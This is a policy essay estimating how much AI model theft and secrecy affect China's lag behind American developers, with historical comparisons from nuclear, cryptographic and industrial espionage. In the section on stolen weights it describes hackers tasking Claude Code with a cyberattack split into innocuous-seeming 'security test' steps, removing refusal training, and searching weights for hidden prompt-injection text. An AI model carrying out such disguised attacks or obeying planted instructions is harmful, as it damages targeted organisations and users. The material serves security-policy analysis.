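RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, meaning each person learns only what their job requires. At the highest of RAND's five levels of protection for insights, this could involve isolated and shielded buildings, government vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. RAND expects these measures to interfere with research more than the equivalent protection for weights would, because they apply to everyday conversation and not just to a few servers.

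### What a stolen method is worth

Unlike stolen weights, a stolen method also helps a rival with every later model. RAND calls this a "generative advantage" and gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people prefer. A rival that had learned the technique before its publication could have made all its later models more useful.

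The earlier formula gives a rough value for such a method. Suppose the leader's secret methods make its training *h* times as efficient as the follower's. The follower's total disadvantage is then 10 × *h*, and its lag is

*t* = log (10 × *h*) / log 15

A secret method that doubles efficiency lengthens a rival's lag by about three months. This delay applies to every model the leader builds until the rival steals the method or finds it independently.

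How soon that happens varies widely. RAND says that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might give one for years. The time depends partly on what outsiders can see. Anyone who used o1 could tell that it reasoned at length before answering, whereas a trick for keeping a training run stable may leave no trace in the finished model. AlphaFold 2 and o1 suggest that competitors need less than a year to reproduce a major advance that they can see. But in both cases the secret came out. A method that a company's rivals still haven't found after three years won't appear in any list of examples, so the known cases probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they are.

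### How long would China take without American help?

Secrecy could delay China by more than six months even if China is only six months behind today. The current lag already reflects whatever Chinese developers gain from distillation, published research, former employees and theft. If those sources save them a great deal of time, the lag is short partly because secrecy is weak, and better secrecy would lengthen it.

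Invented but plausible numbers illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose that American developers have ten times as much compute, but copying and borrowed methods reduce their effective advantage to threefold. With fifteenfold yearly growth, China's lag is log 3 / log 15 years, or about five months, which is close to the measurements. Without copying or borrowed methods, the advantage would be the full tenfold and the lag about ten months. If American companies also kept secret new methods that tripled their training efficiency, the advantage would be thirtyfold and the lag about 15 months. On these assumptions, perfect secrecy would triple China's lag, giving the United States ten more months, but would not prevent China from building equivalent models.

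The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Keeping American methods secret would delay China less if Chinese developers can invent more methods of their own, as DeepSeek did with techniques for using less memory and for training models to reason. But if China's compute grows more slowly than fivefold a year, all of these lags would be longer. At twofold growth, the lag without help would be about 15 months, or almost two years if American methods also stayed secret.

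The published figures also describe competing companies, not what the Chinese state could do in an emergency. The government could pool several firms' chips for one model, and would have no reason to let outsiders test it. Some companies may also care more about price than about being first. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A developer that can sell slightly older capabilities so cheaply may not be trying as hard as it could to reach the frontier.

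Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.5 may be an early sign of what happens when some of the help stops, but a single delay could have many other causes.

### Would a few months matter more if AI sped up research?

Scores on Epoch AI's index have recently risen by 14 points a year, so a state six months behind its rival would trail by 7 points. If AI systems did enough of the research to triple that pace, the same six-month lag would put it 21 points behind, which is about the gap between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

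The lag might not stay at six months, though. If both sides sped up equally, the follower would also reach each level sooner. In the formula, tripling the pace of efficiency gains raises their yearly factor from 3 to 27 and cuts the lag for a tenfold shortage of compute from ten months to under six. The difference in ability at any given moment would stay about the same. Faster research therefore makes each month of lead more valuable, but it helps the leader overall only if it speeds up the leader more than the follower.

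*Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that a leading company could pull further ahead because it has the best models and can run more copies of them on its own research. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the benefit of using models for research was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. The gap in ability could then grow even if the gap in compute did not. A company in that position would have a strong reason to keep its best model for its own researchers, as the SL5 Task Force assumes. A rival that could neither steal the model nor buy its answers would lose its most useful shortcut to catching up.

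But AI systems that do research would also make ideas easier to find. A follower with a model only slightly worse than the leader's could have it propose and test thousands of methods, and would rediscover some of the leader's secrets sooner than human researchers would. Those tests need compute, so the benefit would depend on how many chips the follower could spare.

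## What could a state do with stolen weights?

According to RAND, a state that has copied a frontier model's weights needs only two more things to run it: chips for inference and the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights file. The value of the theft then depends mainly on how many chips the thief has and how soon its own developers would have built an equally good model.

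### What the thief gains at once

A state that stole a model's weights could use the model without the developer monitoring it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, and attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. The Cipher Brief reports that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work on its own. The hackers got Claude to do this by splitting the attack into small, harmless-looking steps and presenting them as routine security tests. With their own copy of the weights, they could have stopped disguising the attack, and Anthropic would have had no traffic to examine.

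A state that stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards with little effort. A model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, and more training can undo this. The state would collect examples of a model complying with such requests and train the stolen model on them, which would make it more likely to comply. Many companies also run separate filters that check questions and answers for dangerous material, but these filters are not part of the weights, so the state could run the model without them.

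The thief can also train the model further on secret material, such as intercepted messages or the manuals of a particular weapon. If the model uses 100 billion weights for each token, training it on a billion tokens, roughly 10,000 books, takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations, at six operations per weight per token. A hundred chips that each perform 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish in under six hours. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 60,000 times as many operations.

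Weights also make it easier to find a model's weaknesses. Someone with the weights can calculate how each change to a prompt would alter the probability of a given reply, while an outsider can only try prompts and see what happens. The thief could use these calculations to search systematically for text that makes the model ignore its instructions, then hide that text in documents or web pages that an American company's AI assistant is likely to read. This would be useful even to a state that didn't need the model's abilities, for as long as its targets kept using the same model.

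Finally, a state with stolen weights could distill the model more effectively than a customer can, because it would also see the hidden reasoning and the token probabilities. But it would have to generate the model's answers on its own chips. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that ordinary distillation uses American infrastructure, which leaves Chinese developers' scarce compute free for other work.

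### What the thief still lacks

A company builds its next model with a training pipeline, which consists of the programs that collect and filter data, the practice tasks, the graders that score the answers, and the software that keeps a run going when chips fail. The weights file contains none of these, so although a thief can adapt the stolen model, they can't rerun its training to correct a mistake.

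The thief also lacks the engineers who know which settings failed, which abilities are unreliable and which test results to distrust, so it has to learn these things by experiment. States that stole weapons designs often had similar trouble using them. China would be better placed than most thieves because its engineers build models only a few months behind the frontier.

American developers tune their software to the chips they own, which are usually Nvidia's or Google's. Moving a stolen model to chips made by Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would mean rewriting part of that software, and Epoch AI considers Huawei's programming tools far less mature than Nvidia's. The model would therefore probably run less efficiently in China at first.

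### How many copies could it run?

The number of copies a thief can run is easy to estimate. Many frontier models use only some of their weights, the "active parameters", for each token. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A chip that performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second can therefore generate about 1,500 tokens a second. The assumed chip speed is cautious, at about 15 percent of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a unit of compute.

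An agent is a program in which the model works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, or about 37 words, then

agents = chips × 1,500 / 50 = chips × 30

A hundred chips would run about 3,000 agents, and 10,000 chips about 300,000.

Memory limits lower these figures. To write a token, a chip must read the active weights from its memory, about 100 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Huawei's Ascend 950DT reads 4 terabytes a second, so if it served a single agent, it could write only 40 tokens a second instead of 1,500. A chip gets closer to the higher figure by using each read of the weights to write tokens for many agents. But each agent also needs memory for the text it is working on, so a chip can serve fewer agents when tasks are long. The model's full set of weights must also be held in memory, and a 2-terabyte model would fill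 14 such chips.

Even if memory cut the output tenfold, 100 chips would still run 300 agents day and night. A state could have them search for software flaws or read stolen email. RAND's standard state hacking operation (OC4) has 100 people, though an agent is not equivalent to a trained hacker. The chips would cost about $2 million, at the $20,000 or so that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported came to roughly 32 billion tokens. The chips could write that many in two and a half days at full speed, or in 25 days with the tenfold reduction.

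### How many chips does China have?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has both tightened and loosened the rules since then. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security loosened them in January for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau used to refuse licences for these chips by default and now decides case by case. Exporters must certify that US supply is sufficient, have the chips tested in the United States and check who will use them, including remotely, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. American rules still bar sales of the newer Blackwell chips to China, though CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that President Trump suggested allowing them in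 two or three years.

On 16 November 2026 the bureau tightened the rules on renting compute. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, and chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil face extra licensing requirements, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that IFP had estimated remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. The restrictions may affect China's ordinary AI development more than its use of stolen weights, because a state that ran a stolen American model on rented machines in Malaysia would risk discovery by the machines' owner or American investigators.

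Smuggled chips don't have this drawback. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, many of them in cases not yet proven in court, and Epoch AI assumes that only about a quarter of all smuggling comes to light. IFP expects smuggling to matter less in future, supplying 7 percent of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

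One of the few proven cases is that of Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global, who both pleaded guilty in October 2025. Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about eight months, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips as believed to have reached China. Hsu and the others falsified the shipping papers, and more than $50 million of the money came from China by wire transfer. Prosecutors also allege that workers for another defendant, who has pleaded not guilty, relabelled chips in American warehouses with the name of an invented company, "SANDKYAN". The department announced the case on the day the government moved to permit sales of the H200, according to The Wire China.

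China's own production of AI chips is small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia makes the equivalent of 23 million. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

But the gap is narrower for running a model than for training one. Generating tokens depends heavily on how fast a chip can read memory, so Huawei's 950DT may be as good value as Nvidia's much faster B300. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, each provides about 0.2 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei's difficulty is making enough chips, since Epoch AI thinks the company can get memory for only about 320,000 950DTs in 2026.

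Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute vary with what they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of it at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and finds that about 10 percent of the compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 percent in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts one Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

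The table applies the earlier assumptions to these quantities and treats each H100-equivalent as one chip.

| Chips | Agents at 30 per chip | Agents if memory cuts this tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | 300 |
| 1,776 (Hao Global's chips) | 53,000 | 5,300 |
| 10,000 | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| 81,000 (Huawei's Horinger site) | 2.4 million | 240,000 |
| 2.8 million (ChinaTalk's total) | 84 million | 8.4 million |

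China has more than 700 million workers. If it stopped all other AI work, it would have enough compute to give an agent to roughly one worker in nine, or one in ninety given the memory limit. A hacking unit could work with a small part of the chips one smuggler delivered. Scarce chips would therefore keep China from using a stolen model throughout its economy long before they hindered espionage. A government worried about hacking can't rely on chip controls to make a theft harmless, so it still needs weight security.

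### How quickly a stolen model loses value

A stolen model is unlikely to stay the best for long, because the lead among frontier models can change within weeks, as it did in front-end coding when Kimi K3 overtook Fable 5. But even a model that had slipped to third place would benefit a state whose own best model was worse.

Let *L* be the number of months after a model's release when the thief's own developers would match it, and *d* the number of months after release when the thief has the stolen copy running. The stolen model is then useful for

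*L* − *d* months

In the earlier illustration, China needs eight months to build an equivalent model. If it has a stolen copy running after two, it gains a six-month advantage over its own models, which shrinks to nothing as its developers catch up. To keep that advantage, China would have to steal the next model too, possibly from a company that had discovered the first theft and improved its defences.

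If the thief copies a model before its release, *d* can be negative. A thief who took GPT-4 as soon as it finished training could have used it for about seven months before its release. In the illustration, that head start would extend the useful period from six months to about 15. The Cipher Brief opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the real risk lies in such internal models.

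Some benefits also continue after the stolen model is outdated. Hackers who use it to break into a network and install a hidden way back in keep their access. Answers collected from it for distillation remain useful for training the thief's later models. The advantage in finding new software flaws probably fades sooner, because defenders get better models and repair the flaws.

### A stolen model that speeds up research

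A state would gain the largest lasting benefit from stealing a model that could do AI research. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) describes such a theft. It supplements *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. China is about six months behind the United States until early that year, when it steals the weights of Agent-2, the most advanced American model. The American government learns of the theft within a month, but even with its help, the developer needs about a year to get from roughly SL3 to SL5. Dean expects the theft to narrow the American lead significantly.

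Stolen weights could help China's research modestly or decisively, depending on how much better the stolen model is at research than China's own. Suppose that Chinese researchers work *a* times as fast with the stolen model as they would without AI, and *b* times as fast with their own best model. If the stolen model stays useful for *T* months, the theft gains them the equivalent of (*a* − *b*) × *T* months of research without AI. If *a* is 2, *b* is 1.5 and *T* is six, the gain is three months, and China keeps it after the model is obsolete. If *a* were 10 and *b* were 3, the gain over the same six months would be 42 months.

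Chips limit this gain more than they limit hacking. A few hundred chips can run the agents that propose ideas and write code, but testing the ideas may take many thousands. If experiments take half the research time and can't go faster without more chips, a model that makes everything else ten times as fast makes research overall only 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times as fast. The American developer would also be using Agent-2 or something better, on far more chips.

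In Dean's scenario, China has more than the weights. He assumes that the leading American company has roughly 2,000 employees with access to important research secrets, and that at the peak in 2026 about 1 percent of them, or 20 people, are passing those secrets to China. Their reports would supply part of the know-how a weights file lacks. He also assumes that China starts merging its AI companies into one national project around the middle of 2026, which would pool their chips.

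Dean warns that many of his predictions are highly uncertain, and only some have proved correct. Later measurements fit the six-month lag, but in November 2026 China's leading developers were still competing companies. Epoch AI judged that models were not yet a decisive help to research in April 2026. If so, a theft at that time would probably have gained China a few months at most. The danger Dean describes would come from a later model, which its developer might be using internally well before announcing it.

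## What happened when states kept earlier technologies secret?

Past cases can test the claim that a determined state always gets the technology in the end. But if a state tries for ten years and gives up, saying it wasn't really determined would make the claim impossible to disprove. A fairer version is that states with money, scientists and a strong motive usually succeed, and do so soon enough to make secrecy pointless. The atomic bomb, Khosla's own comparison, is better evidence that such states succeed than that they succeed that quickly.

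### The Soviet atomic bomb

In September 1944, ten months before the first nuclear test, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw America's wartime science, wrote to the Secretary of War that any country with good scientific and technical resources could reach the position America held then in three or four years. In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, also expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the head start once the United States had shown that the bomb worked. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years. He was counting on the weakness of Soviet industry and on an Anglo-American effort to buy up the world's good uranium ore.

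The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test. The scientists' estimate had been nearly right and Groves's badly wrong. The CIA had more recent information, but in July 1949 it still considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

Spies helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of it. The historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. In 1951, a committee of the US Congress put the gain at eighteen months or more. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, is more sceptical because the Soviet programme was short of uranium, which design information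 could not supply. The physicist Yuli Khariton recalled that the uranium Soviet troops found in Germany saved about a year.

Soviet physicists also had their own design, which was lighter and more powerful than the American one. They tested it in September 1951, two years after testing their copy of the American one. So Holloway's range looks about right for the design, though the spies also supplied information on reactors and uranium enrichment.

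On these estimates, perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six. The monopoly would still have ended, but two more years could have mattered a great deal, because the Korean War began in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test.

### The gas centrifuge

Making the explosive material is the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and a bomb needs a far higher share. A gas centrifuge spins a uranium compound so fast that the slightly heavier molecules drift outward. Each machine separates the isotopes only a little, so a plant passes the gas through a long series of machines.

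Governments have tried for decades to stop the spread of centrifuges by controlling exports. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) argues that export controls cannot work for much longer and may already have stopped working. Kemp examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could build the basic machine of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could cover. He was arguing against the belief that, outside a few advanced countries, a state's ability to build nuclear arms depends on what it can import (Nextgov, *Expert*, 2014). He also found that existing policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes (MIT News, *3 Questions*).

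But several of the best-known programmes had foreign help. The Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe developed a centrifuge as a prisoner in the Soviet Union. Wood and colleagues report that after his release in 1956, American intelligence agents found him and eventually persuaded him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia, which led to a new generation of machines in the United States and Europe. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs home. The technology then went from Pakistan to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

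This is consistent with Kemp's argument, because a state that could build a centrifuge by itself may still prefer to steal or buy one to save time. Libya's case counts against the view that theft always works. Libya bought designs and thousands of parts from Khan's network, but it had not built a working enrichment plant when it began giving them up in late 2003.

If Kemp is right, most states could have tried for a bomb and chose not to. He therefore wants nonproliferation policy to focus more on motives than on technology, especially since a secret centrifuge plant is very hard to detect. That advice would be hard to apply to AI. A country can decide it is safer without nuclear weapons, but Chinese companies want frontier models for the same commercial reasons as American ones.

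### Unwritten knowledge

Engineers don't write down everything they know. In Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie define explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols, and so store and copy in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge hasn't been written down, and perhaps can't be, so it passes mainly from person to person.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued from the history of nuclear programmes and the recollections of weapons designers that making the bomb depends on both explicit knowledge, which can be written down, and tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice. They concluded that if design work stopped and the designers had no successors, the world would partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. Anyone who wanted them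 again would have to partly reinvent them and could not just copy old plans.

The British programme fits this argument. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and first tested one in October 1952, almost six years later, even though it had sent scientists, including Fuchs, to Los Alamos. The Manhattan Project had taken about three years. But Britain was also much poorer and spent far less, so unwritten knowledge can't explain the whole difference.

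A later American case gives clearer evidence. In the 2000s the United States began to refurbish its W76 warheads and found that it could no longer make one of their materials, called Fogbank. Most of the people who had made it in the 1980s had left, and they had kept few records. Engineers rebuilt the production process, but it did not produce the right material until they discovered that the original had depended on an impurity. Nobody had previously recognised the impurity's importance, so a foreign spy with the complete American files would have had the same trouble.

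An experiment at the Livermore laboratory in the 1960s suggests that secrecy may not stop others from designing a nuclear weapon. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how the laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. Within about three years they had a design that the laboratory considered workable. Weapons experts gave them some help by telling them what the result would be when they described a test they wanted to run.

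Designing a nuclear weapon is also a small part of the work of building one. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives an admittedly incomplete list of other requirements: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists and chemists, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, a test site, and institutions that can run a large construction project. The physicists in the Livermore experiment could ignore nearly all of these.

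### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

After Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of the bomb, Soviet engineers still had to build reactors, extract plutonium and machine it. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Tacit knowledge therefore protects a finished model much less than it protected the bomb.

Training methods are more like bomb-making, because both depend partly on what engineers have learned from failures. A rival that stole a developer's code would probably repeat some of the developer's failures. But it would repeat fewer than Britain did when building its bomb, because code and experiment logs record far more of the work than weapons designers wrote down, and because Chinese engineers already train models of nearly the same quality.

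The nuclear comparison is also misleading because bombs stay useful much longer than AI models. A bomb built in 1949 could still destroy a city in 1969, and once the Soviet Union had enough bombs, it hardly mattered that the American ones were better. The purpose of nuclear secrecy was therefore to prevent or delay the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. An AI model soon goes out of date, so a single theft is worth less than Fuchs's was, but every new model has to be kept secret too.

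A nuclear test is hard to hide. An American aircraft picked up fallout from the first Soviet test within days, and President Truman announced the test in September 1949. Nothing similar would reveal that a foreign government was running a stolen model in its own data centre.

The closest resemblance is between uranium and chips, which are both physical, scarce and easier to count than ideas. Groves's forecast failed largely because he assumed uranium would stay scarce. The Soviet Union mined low-grade ore, took over mines in eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia, and found more uranium at home. People who rely on export controls make a similar assumption about chips. They have a better case than Groves had, because advanced chips have to be manufactured, while uranium can be found and mined. But they could still be wrong if Chinese manufacturers learn to make enough advanced chips.

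### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to send each other coded messages first had to agree on a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that this was unnecessary in principle. A receiver could publish one key for locking messages and keep secret a second key for unlocking them. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do this, reportedly in a single evening. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, soon found a second method.

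The arithmetic fits on a postcard. The receiver picks two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, multiplies them to get *n*, and publishes *n* and another number *e*. To send the number *m*, the sender calculates

*c* = *m*ᵉ mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The receiver gets the message back with a private number *d*:

*m* = *c*ᵈ mod *n*

This works if *e* × *d* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (*p* − 1) × (*q* − 1). For example, if *p* = 3, *q* = 11, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, then *n* = 33. The message 4 becomes 4³ = 64, which leaves 31 when divided by 33, and 31⁷ leaves 4 again. An eavesdropper who wants *d* has to find *p* and *q* from *n*. When the primes have hundreds of digits, nobody knows how to do this in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

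GCHQ kept all this secret until 1997, but academics discovered it independently within a few years. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea in 1976, along with a version of Williamson's method. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found the method above, of which Cocks's was a special case. GCHQ had Ellis's idea to itself for six years, and Cocks's method for less than four. The academics stole nothing and didn't know that anyone had succeeded before them. Britain had made little use of the invention, while American companies built a business on it.

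Cryptographic discoveries are the best historical match for the algorithmic insights behind AI, which can be just as compact. AI developers should rediscover each other's insights even faster than cryptographers did, since a released model shows them that something new is possible. But rediscovery can still take many years. In 1974, IBM researchers designing a cipher for the US government discovered a powerful way to attack such ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They kept it quiet at the National Security Agency's request, and no outsider published it until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir did in 1990. Keeping an AI insight secret for sixteen years would be enormously valuable, but is probably less likely, because few academics worked on ciphers in the 1970s, while thousands of researchers now look for better ways to train models.

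### Stolen plans and Chinese fighter aircraft

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete, and within a few years Imperial Germany had comparable ships. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) contrast this with China's long struggle to build fighter jets as good as America's. They argue that military technology has become so much more complex that imitation no longer saves time or money, even for a country with good hackers.

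Complex machines are hard to copy partly because their parts affect each other. A machine with 10 parts has 45 pairs of parts that could interfere, and a machine with 1,000 parts has almost 500,000. Stolen drawings show how the finished parts fit together, but not the problems that led the engineers to that arrangement. The tolerances are also tight. A failure rate of 0.1 percent would be unacceptable in the engine of a single-engine fighter such as the F-35, according to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). Gilli and Gilli wrote in The Washington Post that China had not mastered the materials and processes for such engines, in which extremely small deviations matter.

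They concede that stolen information can be decisive near the end of a project. Engineers on the F-117 stealth aircraft estimated that the last 10 percent of the work accounted for 40 percent of the cost, so a country that has reached that stage might gain a lot from learning exactly how to make one material.

Other evidence is less discouraging for imitators. Testimony from 2014 in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* credits research spending, better manufacturing and "a healthy dose of espionage" with making Chinese weapons good enough for many foreign buyers, at much lower prices. China had struggled with engines for decades, but by 2021 it was displaying its J-20 stealth fighter with Chinese ones.

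Gilli and Gilli's argument about complexity applies least to stolen weights, which need no machining, and best to making advanced chips, which takes hundreds of steps at tolerances far finer than an engine's. China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory suggests that the argument still holds for chips.

### East Germany's industrial espionage

The most thorough measurement of what a state gains by stealing technology comes from East Germany. Western embargoes cut the country off from much foreign technology, and its secret police, the Stasi, ran a large network of informants in Western companies and universities. A database of their reports survived the regime's collapse, and *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) used it to estimate how the reports affected East German productivity.

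A 2017 working paper by Glitz and Meyersson describes the data in detail. The database records 189,725 pieces of information from 2,968 informants, with keywords for the content of each. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign the items to 16 industries. For each industry they also calculated total factor productivity, which is the output that the amounts of labour and machinery can't account for. They then tested whether the gap between West and East Germany shrank in industries that had recently received more stolen information. In simplified form, their equation is

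change in gap over the next three years = *ρ* × *S* / *Y* + other factors

*S* is the number of items received in the previous three years, *Y* is the industry's output in East Germany, and the other factors include patent applications and the initial size of the gap. A negative *ρ* means that espionage narrowed the gap. In the working paper, *ρ* was −0.049, and a typical (one standard deviation) increase in *S* / *Y* was 1.4 items per million euros of output. Such an increase therefore narrowed the gap by 0.049 × 1.4, or about 7 percentage points on the paper's logarithmic scale.

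The Stasi might have spied hardest on industries that were about to catch up anyway, which would make espionage look more useful than it was. To address this, Glitz and Meyersson looked separately at changes in the flow of information that the Stasi probably had not planned, such as those after a productive informant dropped out, and estimated a larger benefit. They also found no similar overall effect in 18 other developed countries, which had received none of the stolen information.

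The published version of "Industrial Espionage and Productivity" estimates that, without espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower by the end of the Cold War. According to the working paper, East German industry was about 35 percent as productive as West German industry in 1989, so a 13.3 percent reduction would have left it about 30 percent as productive. The working paper put the loss at only about 6 percent, so the result depends a good deal on choices in the analysis. In both versions, espionage helped East Germany but left it far behind.

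The Stasi concentrated on computers and electronics, which accounted for about two-thirds of the pieces of information that Glitz and Meyersson could match to an industry. West German productivity in that industry was 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. In their working paper, Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the 1989 figure would have been 6.6 times without the stolen information. Even a huge espionage effort could not close the gap in the industry that changed fastest. In 1988 informants delivered the technology for a one-megabit memory chip. The state company Carl Zeiss Jena presented samples to the country's leader that year, but East Germany never mass-produced the chip.

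Most of East Germany's benefit from spying came from a few excellent reports. The Stasi gave its "very valuable" rating to only 2.8 percent of the items it graded. A rival may therefore gain more from one well-placed source in a frontier AI laboratory than from masses of ordinary files. The benefit was also greatest where East Germany was already close to the West: *ρ* was −0.388 in the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps and −0.032, too small to distinguish from zero, in the quarter with the largest. China is only months behind in AI, so it should be able to use what it steals much better than East Germany could in electronics.

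Espionage also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents afterwards. Patent counts may exaggerate the decline in research, since engineers who copy an IBM computer have nothing new to patent. But Meyersson thinks the effect on research is real and, in remarks reprinted by OODA Loop, described espionage as a way to keep up and "not a strategy to become a world leader". The historian Kristie Macrakis, who studied the Stasi's files, considers its spying mostly futile as a way to overtake the West and thinks East Germany should have invested in innovation, according to Gudrais's *The Seductions of Snooping* (2008). The Soviet Union had similar trouble, and many of its acquisitions led to technical dead ends, as The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) notes.

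East German engineers may still have learned something lasting from the stolen material. *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (Hünermund and Hipp, 2024) traced more than 25,000 East German inventors after 1990, when most of their employers closed or changed hands. Those in fields where espionage had given access to Western knowledge were more likely to keep inventing in reunified Germany. This suggests that people can learn from copying, at least if they already have the skill to understand what they copy.

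The comparison between China and East Germany is imperfect because China has a vast home market, trades with the West, and has AI researchers who publish methods that Americans use. Chinese companies have many sources of information besides theft, so stolen information is less likely to displace the others.

### What theft does to the victim

A theft can hurt the victim even if the thief gains little. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2026) collected 164 publicly known cases of espionage against American firms. China was the beneficiary in 80 percent of them. Within five years of a successful theft, the victims' revenue and research spending were roughly 40 percent lower than Kao and Tadepalli would otherwise expect. Firms whose attackers got nothing showed no such decline, which makes it more likely that the theft itself caused it.

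American exports in the affected industries also fell by about 40 percent over ten years, but Chinese companies did not visibly increase their share of the world market. Kao and Tadepalli are less sure of these industry figures, because Chinese exports were rising even where espionage had failed.

If these results carried over to AI, securing model weights would be worth paying for even if China could build equivalent models soon afterwards. But they may not carry over fully, because the revenue losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a stolen technology would otherwise have stayed valuable for years. AI companies spend heavily on research and replace their models within months, so they might recover faster, though a theft of their methods could do more lasting harm.

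### The cases nobody hears about

Famous cases make states seem more successful at acquiring technologies than they are, because failures are more easily forgotten. The Soviet bomb is well known, but few people remember Libya's unused centrifuge parts. Suppose that 30 states try to acquire a technology and half succeed. If nine in ten successes become famous but only three in ten failures do, people will know of about 14 successes and 4 or 5 failures. Judging from those cases, they would estimate a success rate of about 75 percent, when the actual rate was 50 percent.

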